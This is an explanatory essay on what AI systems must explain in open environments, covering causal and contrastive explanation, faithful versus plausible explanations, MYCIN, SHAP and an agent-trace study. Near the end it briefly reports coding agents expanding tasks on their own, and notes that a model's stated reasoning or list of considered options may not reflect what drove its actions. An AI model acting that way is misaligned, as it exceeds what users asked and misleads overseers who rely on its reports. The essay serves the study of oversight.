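# What AI systems must be able to explain in open, unstructured environments

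## What counts as an explanation, and what makes an environment open?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems' behaviour understandable to the people who deal with them. It began with expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which could print the rules behind a conclusion. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) traces that work back more than four decades. Interest revived with neural networks, which learn from data and contain no readable rules.

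Much of the newer research concerns narrow applications, which have fixed inputs, a fixed set of outputs and one known kind of decision. A bank's model for scoring loan applications is a typical case. It takes a form with perhaps twenty fields and returns a score, and an unsuccessful applicant wants to know which entries lowered it. Rörbeck (2022), in *Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence*, complained that recent studies had looked almost exclusively at neural networks and at which inputs led to which outputs.

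The behavior of a household robot, or of a general-purpose software agent that uses websites and files, is harder to explain. These systems meet situations that nobody listed in advance and act over many steps, so people want an explanation to include more than a ranking of inputs.

Suppose a robot is working in an office building it has never entered before. Someone in the ground-floor workshop cuts a hand, and a colleague sends the robot for a first-aid kit. The robot has a camera, wheels, an arm and a language model that picks its next move, but no floor plan. It rolls past the nearest door to a storeroom at the far end of the corridor. The storeroom has a kit inside, but the door is locked, so the robot turns back and returns after six minutes with a kit from the kitchen. The colleague, who had expected to wait one minute, asks why it took so long.

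### An answer to somebody's question

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey that drew on more than 250 social science publications, treats an explanation as a causal answer to a why-question. *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning* (Thórisson, 2021) adds a condition that makes such answers testable, which is that a valid explanation identifies circumstances whose absence would have led to a different outcome. Together, these accounts make an explanation an answer to a recipient's question that cites what made the difference to an outcome. The recipient may be another AI agent, since Čyras and colleagues expect agents to question one another about their intended actions.

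The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave "made the difference" a formal shape, which Miller summarises informally. Describe the situation by a set of variables. A set of events E, each of the form Y = y, is an actual cause of an outcome X = x if it meets these conditions:

- E and X = x both really happened.
- With some other values for the variables in E, X = x would not have happened.
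- E is minimal, so it contains nothing irrelevant.

Let X be the robot's return time, with the value "late", and let Y be the state of the storeroom door, with the value "locked". Both held. If the door had been unlocked, the robot would have brought back the storeroom kit on time. The door was also grey, but adding its colour to E would break the last condition. The result can be checked by experiment. In Rörbeck's example, if the lock is supposed to explain why a door failed to open, one can unlock it and try again.

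The test can fail when there is a backup cause. Miller describes a car that his wife unlocks with the key just before he would have unlocked it with the remote. Her key unlocked the car, even though the car would have ended up unlocked without it. Describing the outcome more precisely (unlocked at that moment, by that key) usually fixes the problem. This matters here because a system that pursues a goal has many backups. When one route fails, it tries another, so removing any single step may leave the final result unchanged.

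Even a correct list of causes is too long to serve as an answer. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals, and also because there was oxygen in the atmosphere. People give the seals as the explanation because oxygen is present at every launch, and psychologists cited by Miller found that people tend to select the abnormal condition. The right answer also depends on what the recipient already knows. Rörbeck gives the example of explaining why a cat is wet. If everyone can see the rain, the answer should be that the cat went outside, but if everyone saw the cat go out, the answer should be that it is raining. Both answers are true in each case, but the recipient learns something from only one of them.

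### Why this rather than that

Most people who ask why something happened mean "why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unsaid. Miller regards this as one of the most important findings for explainable AI. Such questions and their answers are called contrastive. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil.

His example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", answered with "Because she was hot." That is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed. It is useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would have led to either. Lipton's Difference Condition requires a cause of the event, P, that has no counterpart in the events that led to the foil, Q, not happening. Being hot doesn't meet this condition when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since Elizabeth was just as hot while it stayed off.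 The foil is an alternative outcome, so it differs from the "other values" in Halpern and Pearl's definition, which are alternatives to the cause.

An explanation can be shorter when it only has to say why one thing happened rather than another. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. If someone asks why it labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle, it can answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes, wings or stingers. Similarly, if the robot's colleague asks why it went to the storeroom rather than through the nearest door, the robot can answer that the storeroom had a sign reading "Supplies" and the nearest door had no sign. But if the colleague meant "rather than asking at reception", the sign doesn't answer the question.

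So the explainer has to find out or guess which foil the recipient has in mind. There is no safe default. Even if the explainer reads a bare "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?", a full answer would have to give all the causes of P, as Lipton showed.

Most of the writers in Miller's survey think every why-question has an implicit foil. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber disagree. They hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact, usually because they are curious how it fits into the world, and that answering them takes an unbroken causal chain over time. This objection has some force for systems that act over many steps. The colleague with the bandage wants a contrast, but someone investigating an accident with the same robot may well want the whole chain, because they do not yet know which link is surprising.

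### The event, the action and the reasoning

The question "Why did it take so long?" combines several things that need explaining. One is an event in the world: the storeroom was locked. The cause was something in the building, perhaps a caretaker who locks up at five, and the robot may have no way of knowing about it.

Another is what the robot did. It went to the storeroom first, and an explanation would include its goal, the sign it had read and the alternatives open to it. Miller discusses a planner for search-and-rescue robots, which must balance searching, taking pictures, delivering first-aid packages and returning to refuel, and suggests that questions about goals may be more common there than with an image classifier.

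Another thing to explain is the reasoning behind the action, meaning the computation that led the robot to make this move and no other. Often even the developers don't understand it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the company does not understand how its Claude models do most of what they do.

People can easily mistake an explanation of one of these for an explanation of another. Rörbeck mentions image classifiers that recognised horse pictures by a watermark. Discovering the watermark explains how the classifier works, but it doesn't explain anything about horses. This mistake is harder to notice between action and reasoning. Miller distinguishes explanation from justification, which shows why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how the system reached it. "Storerooms usually contain first-aid kits" justifies the robot's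 move, but it would justify the move equally well if the robot simply went to the end of every corridor it entered.

Difference-making also applies inside a model, where researchers can sometimes intervene directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is decent evidence that the Texas feature caused the original answer. However, Šekrst and Geld stress that the features belong to a substitute network trained to imitate the original model, although the changed answer came from the original itself. The method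 also takes a lot of human labour for each prompt.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a system's behaviour can be convincing but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the behaviour.

Šekrst and Geld use the Mechanical Turk as an example of how a demonstration can be convincing without explaining anything. Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited the machine, which seemed to play chess, in the eighteenth century, and he would open it to show the audience its gears and switches. Seeing the clockwork was the most convincing part of the show, but it explained none of the moves, because a chess master hidden inside was making them.

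An explanation can mislead even when no one intends to deceive. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a text generator that learns from explanations written by people to explain another model's decisions. Its explanations are after-the-fact, often called "post-hoc", because they are constructed outside the process that made the decision. The training rewards sentences that resemble what a person would write, but doesn't check them against what the other model did.

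Asking people whether an explanation seems right will not reveal whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge this, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would come to rely on the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task without learning anything true about how the model works.

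Researchers disagree about how much plausibility should count. Miller argues that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to build trust or get people to act in some positive way. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because people also give explanations to justify themselves and to persuade. Miller's position is hard to defend for a system whose mistakes somebody has to correct, since a colleague who accepts a reassuring story about crowded corridors will leave the storeroom locked.

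Faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information and will not match the process on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and cases, instead of refuting it with a single counter-example. Measuring faithfulness by degree is still an unsolved problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can change with the task or model.

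### Open environments

Thórisson supplies the most exact account of the settings that robots and general-purpose agents work in. A world, in his notation, is

W = ⟨V, F, ℜ, S₀, T⟩

where V is a set of variables, F the functions that change their values over time, ℜ the relations among them, S₀ the initial state and T time. At any moment an agent can observe only a subset of the variables, Vₒ, and can manipulate only some, Vₘ. Thórisson assumes that Vₒ is vastly smaller than V and that the number of relations approaches infinity. It follows that the agent will never meet every combination of things the world can produce. It cannot even be sure that two situations are the same when its sensors register no difference between them.

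An environment is open if nobody can list in advance all the objects, events and tasks it might contain, and if the system observes only part of it. Thórisson calls such worlds infinite, and his main example is the physical world, but an environment doesn't have to be literally infinite to count as open here.

The loan model is at the closed end of the range. Its designers chose the twenty fields, and it receives all of them every time. Twenty yes-or-no fields allow 1,048,576 different applications, but the environment is still closed because every application combines entries specified in advance. Thórisson's learner, by contrast, has to cope with new kinds of elements and relations that its designers did not foresee. The applicant's life is as open as anyone else's, but the model receives only what the form records, so an explanation of the score need not go beyond the form.

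Openness comes in degrees. A warehouse with numbered shelves is more open than a loan form and less open than an unfamiliar office, where the next door may lead to a kitchen, a server room or a room full of people. Openness depends partly on what the designers knew about the particular place. Thórisson distinguishes a single environment, such as "my kitchen", from a family of environments, such as kitchens in the Western world. In his example, his own kitchen has no saucepan, but a robot built for all Western kitchens has to allow for one.

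Physical mess is one form of openness, but not a reliable sign of it. A bin of jumbled screws is a fairly closed environment for a machine that only picks out screws. The web has no physical clutter, but it is very open. A software agent that books a trip sees one page at a time, on sites that strangers run and redesign without notice, and it can change very little of what it sees. It may encounter a form, warning or request that its designers did not anticipate.

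Explanation is difficult in open environments because what made the difference may lie outside what the system observed. A robot can report that a locked door delayed it. But the caretaker's habit of locking up at five made just as much difference to the delay, and the robot can't report that habit because it has never seen the caretaker.

### Agents and the records they leave

An agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing, choosing an action and taking it. The robot is an agent, and so is a language model that uses software tools such as a web browser or a calendar.

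The agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of its states, actions and observations during one task. For the robot, this runs from the order in the workshop to the handover of the kit. An execution trace is the recorded part of that trajectory, and it can lack the information needed to explain what the agent did. If the robot saved one camera frame every ten seconds, the sign on the storeroom may be in the trajectory but missing from the trace.

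A trace can be used to build an explanation, but the more complete it is, the less it resembles one. Čyras and colleagues note that early expert systems listed the rules they had applied but left out their general goals and their strategy for solving the problem. Rörbeck describes Debrief, an explanation program that stored the states of simulated agents and answered questions after the simulation had ended. It looked for causes by rerunning the simulation with some of those states changed. Events in a real office can't be rerun, so a comparable test for the robot would need a simulation that matches the building well enough.

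Agents built on language models often also leave a record called a chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer or action. Before setting off, the robot's model might have written that a room marked "Supplies" was likely to contain a first-aid kit. This explanation is plausible, but it is faithful only if the sign influenced where the robot went. Removing the sign and observing where the robot goes would test this.

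## Why do explanation methods for narrow applications fall short?

Two kinds of explanation have worked well in narrow applications. Expert systems could replay the rules that led to a conclusion. Feature attribution, a newer method, scores how much each input contributed to one output. Both depend on designers deciding in advance what the system can take into account and what it can decide, which nobody can do for an open environment.

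### Rule traces in MYCIN

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules from experts, with numbers for how strongly each conclusion followed. During a consultation, it asked the doctor about the patient and chained rules until it could name the likely organisms and recommend a drug.

The doctor could respond to any question by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established, which is that the organism is rod-shaped, Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and able to live with or without oxygen.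 Then it gives the rule it is trying to apply. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. Typing WHY again brings up the next goal, which is to use the category to identify the organism.

HOW works in the other direction. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established the fact about the oxygen, it cites Rule 027. For the stain, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

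Both commands relied on a record called the history tree. Each node was a goal and listed the questions and rules the program had tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded. When a rule needed a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal beneath the current one. The program answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. The developers had built all the rules from a library of 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so the program could translate even a new rule into English without anyone writing a description of it.

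MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached some conclusions. When a doctor asked, it looked for the rules that would have led to the conclusion and reported what had blocked them. For example, one rule suggests the bacterium Neisseria if the organism is Gram-negative and round, so a rod-shaped organism would block it. MYCIN could easily give such contrastive answers because it had a complete list of the rules that could have produced the alternative.

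These explanations were faithful in an unusually direct way because the program printed the same rules it reasoned with. They also gave doctors something specific to disagree with. Lacave and Díez point out in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (2004) that without an explanation, users cannot reject an expert system's recommendation when it is wrong.

### What the rules left out

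In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey found that MYCIN's rules were poor teaching material when he used them in GUIDON, a program for tutoring medical students. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule didn't include this reason, so MYCIN could cite the rule without being able to justify it. A doctor with no other drug available would need the reason to judge whether to break the rule.

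The order of MYCIN's questions was even harder to explain. The program tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only when someone had entered each rule. If a doctor wanted to know why it had asked about alcoholism before steroids, the accurate answer was that the alcoholism rule had a lower number, which had no medical significance. In other places the order did have a medical purpose, such as establishing that a patient has meningitis before asking whether it is bacterial, but the people who wrote the rules had never recorded that purpose.

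Long chains of reasoning were another problem. Lacave and Díez note that it is very difficult to get a coherent argument out of MYCIN when it has chained many rules. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) adds that a line of reasoning mainly serves engineers who need to check that a system's logic is sound. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), early expert systems failed to catch on because the doctors and other experts meant to use them did not understand the reasoning behind the systems' recommendations.

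Such replays of reasoning led the computer scientists William Swartout and Johanna Moore to call for more sophisticated explanation facilities in 1993, as Langley, Meadows and colleagues recount in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2017). Swartout and Moore had been working on a framework named the Explainable Expert System, and Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, had already listed what it was meant to achieve. These were among their demands:

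- **Fidelity.** An explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the program has to generate it from the knowledge it uses to solve problems. Text that a programmer wrote in advance will drift away from what the program does.
- **Several kinds of knowledge.** Users' questions call for definitions, facts about the field, problem-solving methods and a record of the run.
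- **Responsiveness.** People often fail to understand the first explanation they get, so the system must handle follow-up questions.
- **Sensitivity.** The answer should depend on the recipient's knowledge and goals and on the conversation so far.
- **Extensibility.** Developers must be able to add types of question that nobody foresaw at design time.

One program built on the framework advised people on improving their Lisp code. In Moore and Paris's example, it recommends replacing one command with another and justifies this by pointing out the one difference between them that affects how easy the code is to maintain. It then defines a technical term because its model of the user indicates that they don't know it.

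That is already close to what Miller asks of an explanation, because it is contrastive, selective and fitted to the recipient. But it was possible only because people had written out the relevant facts, goals and strategies by hand. Nobody can do this for every building a robot might enter. Fidelity is even harder to achieve in a neural network, which contains no rules for a program to translate into English.

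Some researchers abandoned fidelity in this strict sense. Lacave and Díez describe work by Wick and colleagues, who observed that people explaining how they solved a problem don't recount every step, and sometimes add arguments they didn't use. Their prototype, REX, therefore treated explaining as a separate task from reasoning. It took clues about the expert system's reasoning, filtered them, and built an explanation using a separate body of knowledge. The explanation may be easier to follow, but it no longer guarantees that the system reasoned that way. After-the-fact explanations of neural networks have the same weakness.

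### Dividing up a loan score

Feature attribution works on any model that someone can run many times with different inputs, even if the model has no readable rules. *llmSHAP* (2025) describes SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) as one of the most prominent feature attribution methods. SHAP uses a formula from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work on cooperative games for fairly dividing a sum that several players earn together. In SHAP, the players are the features, such as the entries on a loan form, and the sum is the model's output.

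The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, so the right-hand bracket is the change that comes from learning i as well. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. In words, the Shapley value is the average difference that learning a feature makes, over all the orders in which one could learn the features.

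Suppose a loan model uses only income and years employed. Its approval score for a certain applicant is 0.20 with neither known, 0.50 with income alone, 0.30 with years employed alone, and 0.80 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order of learning | Gain from income | Gain from years employed |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then years employed | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Years employed, then income | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
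| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Income therefore receives 0.40 and years employed 0.20. These add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.20 and 0.80. This is a pretty good answer to "What raised the score?" for an applicant or a bank employee.

On their own, the two features raise the score by 0.30 and 0.10. The remaining 0.20 of the increase appears only when the model has both, perhaps because it treats a high income as more reliable when the applicant has kept a job for years. The formula splits this joint effect equally between the features, so the resulting values of 0.40 and 0.20 don't show that a third of the increase came from the combination.

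The calculation also has to define "not known", because the model needs a value in every field. A common solution is to fill the gap with values from other applicants and average the results. A bank can do this easily, since it has thousands of forms with the same fields. The exact calculation takes much more computation as fields are added, because the number of sets doubles with each one. Twenty fields already give over a million sets, so practitioners usually sample some of the orderings at random and accept an estimate.

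LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many small changes to one input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights are the explanation, and they describe the original model's behaviour only near that input.

### Where the assumptions break

The loan calculation starts from a fixed list of features, but the office robot that went looking for a first-aid kit has no such list. Its features might be pixels, objects or words on signs, and some of the objects may be of kinds its designers never considered. Even if everyone agrees to count the "Supplies" sign as a feature, calculating v(S) without the sign requires deciding what the robot would have seen in its place. It could be a bare door, a door with another sign or an empty wall, and the sign's score may differ for each. Unlike the bank, which can take replacement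 values from its other applicants, the robot has no collection of otherwise identical corridors to draw on.

The formula also requires a single decision, because v(S) is one number from one run of the model. The robot made many decisions during its six-minute trip. An engineer could in principle rank what influenced each one, but those separate rankings would not explain the delay.

A loan score also has known alternatives, since it could only have been higher or lower. The robot, by contrast, could have tried the nearest door, asked at reception or called someone, and a feature that explains why it chose the storeroom over the nearest door may not explain why it didn't ask at reception. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that SHAP or LIME can help explain a single step of an agent's work, but only when combined with the actions the agent considered,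 the state it was in and some way of linking the steps.

Perhaps the most serious difference is that an agent helps to produce its own inputs. A loan model's output doesn't change the applicant's income, but a robot may see a locked door only because it decided to go there. For example, a software agent might misread a travel date at step 3, write the wrong date in its notes, and book the wrong flight at step 12. Feature attribution at step 12 could correctly attribute the booking mostly to the note, but it would not reveal that the agent itself had caused the problem nine steps earlier. Treating the steps as features doesn't help either, because Shapley's formula considers them in every possible order, including impossible ones where the booking comes before the note it relied on.

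Language models add another difficulty, even in a narrow application. *llmSHAP* explains that the Shapley value assumes the same input always gives the same output, but most applications deliberately let a language model vary its answers. The principles that make the Shapley value's division of credit fair are then no longer guaranteed to hold.

### An experiment with classifiers and agents

Chaduvula and colleagues compared feature attribution with explanations based on execution traces. They began with a narrow application, sorting online job postings into IT and non-IT jobs. They used two classifiers, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word or pair of words. They slightly changed the inputs and checked whether the attribution method still ranked the words in the same order, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated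 ones. The average correlation was 0.86 for logistic regression and 0.61 for the neural network.

The individual results also made sense. "Software" pushed postings towards IT and "accounting" pushed them away, while "development", which is ambiguous, had almost no effect. But the abstract mentions only the 0.86, which comes from a model simple enough that one can read its weights without SHAP. The rankings were much less stable for the neural network, which needs explaining more. Stability also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model, since a method that always listed the words alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

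The researchers then used two existing sets of tasks for agents. TAU-bench Airline has 50 customer-service tasks in which an agent uses software tools to search for, change and cancel bookings. The agent for these tasks used OpenAI's o4-mini model. AssistantBench has 33 tasks that require finding information on the web, which a browser agent attempted using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers recorded each run's actions, tool calls and observations.

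A third OpenAI model, GPT-5, judged from each run's trace whether the agent had violated each of six rubrics, or standards of behaviour. Its input did not include the correct answers or whether the run had succeeded. The table gives the results for the airline tasks.

| Rubric | What it requires | Flagged in failed runs | Flagged in successful runs | Mean SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Actions fit the goal | 63.2% | 41.9% | 0.473 |
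| State tracking | The agent's picture of the situation stays consistent | 52.6% | 19.4% | 0.422 |
| Tool correctness | Tool calls are valid | 31.6% | 45.2% | 0.415 |
| Tool choice | The tool suits the sub-task | 26.3% | 29.0% | 0.122 |
| Error recovery | The agent notices and repairs errors | 68.4% | 67.7% | 0.115 |
| Plan adherence | The agent keeps to a coherent plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 0.090 |

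State tracking stands out because the judge flagged violations of it 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. An agent violates this rubric when, for example, it keeps using a booking detail that has changed. Chaduvula and colleagues describe failures in which the early steps look reasonable, but inconsistencies build up until the agent makes a tool call it can't undo.

The SHAP scores in the last column come from an attempt to connect the two approaches. The researchers reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one per rubric, and trained a logistic regression to predict success from them. They used SHAP to measure how much each rubric influenced the predictions. The resulting ranking averages the size of each influence and ignores its direction. Tool correctness ranks third, even though the judge flagged violations of it more often in runs that succeeded.

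Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that SHAP can summarise many runs but does not show where or how a particular run went wrong. They stress that the scores explain the logistic regression's predictions, not the agent.

### How much the airline numbers prove

According to the abstract, inconsistent state tracking "reduces success probability by 49%". This is a relative drop, from a 73.5% success rate in runs without the flag to 37.5% in runs with it. The absolute drop is 36 percentage points.

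"Reduces" is also too strong because it implies causation. A task that involves changing several bookings at once may make the agent more likely both to lose track of details and to fail for other reasons. Chaduvula and colleagues list as a limitation that the rubrics mainly support conclusions about correlation. In their results, runs with invalid tool calls succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the others, but the invalid calls are unlikely to have caused the higher success rate. The researchers suspect that agents with this flag were attempting more complex work. Their criticism of SHAP, that it shows only correlations, also applies to the flags.

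The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The percentages match exactly if 31 runs succeeded and 19 failed, with 6 successes and 10 failures flagged for state tracking. But the paper's table of runs lists 28 successes and 22 failures, and the researchers do not explain the difference. Using the 31 and 19, Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives about a 3% probability of a gap at least this unlikely if flag and outcome are unrelated. That would be reasonable evidence for a single rubric chosen in advance, but with six rubrics to choose from, a common correction would require a probability below 1%.

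AssistantBench provides much weaker evidence, because only two of its 33 runs succeeded. That is 6%, although the paper lists an accuracy of 17.39% beside it. The judge flagged poor tool choice in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, and Chaduvula and colleagues call such violations "hard blockers". But if those 15 flags had been distributed at random among the 33 runs, there would have been a 29% chance that neither success was flagged. The same claim about plan adherence is based on one flagged run.

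The researchers sensibly hid the outcomes from the judge, but a trace full of error messages may still reveal that a run is going badly. A flag then partly restates the failure it is supposed to explain. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's labels are subjective, and they report no comparison with human labels. Both agents used models from 2025, so newer agents may fail less often or in different ways.

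The comparison with SHAP was also uneven. SHAP received six yes-or-no values per run, with no information about when anything happened, so it could not have identified a faulty step, whereas the judge had the whole trace. The researchers did not try attribution on the information available to the agent when it chose a particular action, and they did not measure how often the judge identified the right step. Their argument that attribution is badly suited to long runs is convincing, but it follows mostly from how the method works, and this experiment adds little support.

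Even so, the study shows that a trace can support explanations that a ranking of features can't. "The agent kept using the old departure date after the customer had changed it" gives an engineer something to look for in the log, which a score like "State tracking: 0.422" does not. The airline result also suggests an experiment in which someone corrects the agent's picture of the situation halfway through a run and sees whether it succeeds more often. This would test whether state-tracking errors cause failures or only accompany them.

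### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Chaduvula and colleagues propose that an explanation should come with the material needed to check it. Their Minimal Explanation Packet contains the explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and signals of how reliable it is.

For a job-posting classifier, the explanation could be a set of SHAP scores. The context would include the posting, the predicted label and the model's confidence, and the reliability signal would be how stable the scores are when the posting changes slightly. For an airline agent, the explanation would link its stated reasoning steps to its logged actions, because a model's written reasoning can differ from what drove its behaviour. The context would include the customer's request, each tool's inputs and outputs, and any changes to the agent's memory or plan. Reliability checks could include the rubric flags and a replay of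 the run to see whether it gives the same result.

A packet from the office robot might contain the sentence "I tried the storeroom first because of its sign", the camera frame showing the sign, and the result of rerunning the decision with the sign covered. The colleague with the bandage would probably read only the sentence. The frame and the rerun would help an engineer who suspects that the robot goes to the end of every corridor.

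The packet is a sensible format, but Chaduvula and colleagues used its parts to organise their analysis and did not test whether people who receive a packet find faults faster or trust the system more appropriately. The packet also depends on complete logs, which they admit may not exist when recording is patchy or the agent sees only part of its environment. They warn that their findings may not carry over to robots, groups of agents or systems with lasting memories.

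### Where attribution still works

An agent in an open environment usually has parts that do narrow jobs. If the robot uses a separate image classifier to recognise signs, feature attribution can help an engineer check whether the classifier relied on the lettering or on the colour of the door. Attribution can also help find patterns across thousands of runs, provided someone has described the runs in a few meaningful terms.

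Another option is to choose features that developers can still list. *AgentSHAP* (2025) calculates Shapley values for an agent's tools, using random sampling to reduce the computation. An AI travel agent's tasks may be unpredictable, but its developers know which tools it has, such as a calendar, a search engine and a payment tool. The scores can show which tools contributed to a response and might help a developer find tools the agent doesn't need, but they would not explain why the agent used the payment tool before checking the calendar.

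More recent work treats the contents of an agent's trajectory as the possible influences on its actions. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) looks for the factors that led an agent to a particular action, whether or not the task failed. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) proposes a common format for instructions, reasoning, tool use, observations and memory, so that researchers can compare attribution methods across different agents. This gives attribution a list of features again, but the list comes from the log, so these methods cannot score an influence that the log leaves out, such as the caretaker who locks the robot's storeroom at five.

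## What must a general-purpose system be able to explain, and to whom?

A log is useful only if it contains what people will later ask about. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, say that people don't need explanations when mistakes have no severe consequences, or when they have studied and tested a problem so thoroughly that they can trust the system's decisions, as with sorting letters by postcode. A general-purpose system can't meet the second condition, because nobody can test it on situations that nobody foresaw.

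### Explainable agency

Langley and colleagues set out what an autonomous agent should be able to explain, and called this ability explainable agency. In their main example, a military robot plans and carries out a mission with little or no human contact, then gives a summary report and answers a supervisor's questions at a debriefing. They thought such a debriefing was much harder than explaining individual choices as they come up.

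They asked for four abilities, which the robot that fetched the first-aid kit can illustrate:

- The agent should explain the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it chose one. The robot might answer that it thought of asking at reception but expected to have to wait there.
- It should report its actions at different levels of detail and relate them to its goals and plans. "I fetched a kit from the kitchen" may be enough for the colleague, while an engineer may want every turn and every door handle.
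- It should explain how events departed from its plan and how it adapted. On request, it should also suggest what would have been better in hindsight, such as trying the kitchen first, and what it would have done in other circumstances.
- It should use concepts that people know, such as beliefs, goals and everyday activities, however it stores its knowledge internally.

Langley and colleagues argued that such an agent needs three things. First, it must represent its situation, its plans, the choices it faced and the criteria it used in terms people understand. Second, it needs an episodic memory, a record of its own experiences, which would hold the options it considered, how it valued them, what it then did, and any surprise that made it revise the plan. They compared this record to the "think-aloud" transcripts that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon collected from people solving problems.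 Third, the agent must be able to interpret a question, find the relevant part of the record and report it in plain words.

They knew of no system in 2017 that had all four abilities. The closest were agents for simulated air combat and small military units, which recorded their decisions during missions, gave reasons on request and answered what-if questions. But those agents reacted to events using built-in knowledge, so they had no plans of their own to explain.

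The researchers proposed a test in which people rate the agent's answers and then try to predict what it would do in new situations. Success at these predictions is called simulatability, and an agent can't achieve it just by giving answers people like.

### What carries over to language models

The whole account assumes that agents plan by explicit search, comparing possible courses of action before choosing one. A search program must construct each option to compare it, so it can keep the rejected options and their scores. Explaining a choice then mostly means looking up these records. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar advantage in agents built with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A log records the agent's mental states along with its actions, and when someone asks about an action, an algorithm selects the beliefs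 and goals behind it.

A language model writes its next action as text and doesn't have to list the alternatives first. If the colleague asks the robot which other rooms it considered, the model can easily produce a list, but it may make one up in response to the question. Developers can get closer to what Langley and colleagues wanted by making the agent write down several options and their expected results before it acts, although this list is faithful only if the agent's choice depended on it.

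Reporting actions carries over best. The software around the model can record every tool call, whatever the model later writes about it. Language models are also good at condensing long records, but someone must still be able to check their summaries against the log.

An agent can explain a departure from its plan only if it has a plan. Some coding agents, which write and edit software for their users, have a separate planning phase, so a person can compare the written plan with the log. Users have good reason to make this comparison. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise such agents, the agents could interpret a plan differently, make unintended assumptions or expand the task on their own, and developers had to notice when this was happening.

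Langley and colleagues were concerned with agents whose internal formalism would mean nothing to a listener. The demand for human concepts now poses almost the opposite problem. A language model's explanations use everyday terms whether or not those terms correspond to anything in its computation, so familiar wording is poor evidence that an explanation is right.

Episodic memory doesn't come with the model either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that language models retain nothing between calls, so developers have to feed the history back in or store it elsewhere. A memory designed for acting may also be bad for explaining. An agent that shortens its history to save space might keep the location of the kitchen, which will help it next time, but drop the options it rejected. Even with a full record, an agent may answer badly. *REMem* (2026) describes language agents as not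 yet able to recall and reason over their past interactions effectively. Its memory system beat existing ones by 3.4 percentage points on recall tasks and 13.4 on reasoning tasks.

### Source, depth and scope

Two answers to the same question can differ in source and scope. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) classifies explanations along three dimensions so that developers can match what an application needs with what a technique can provide.

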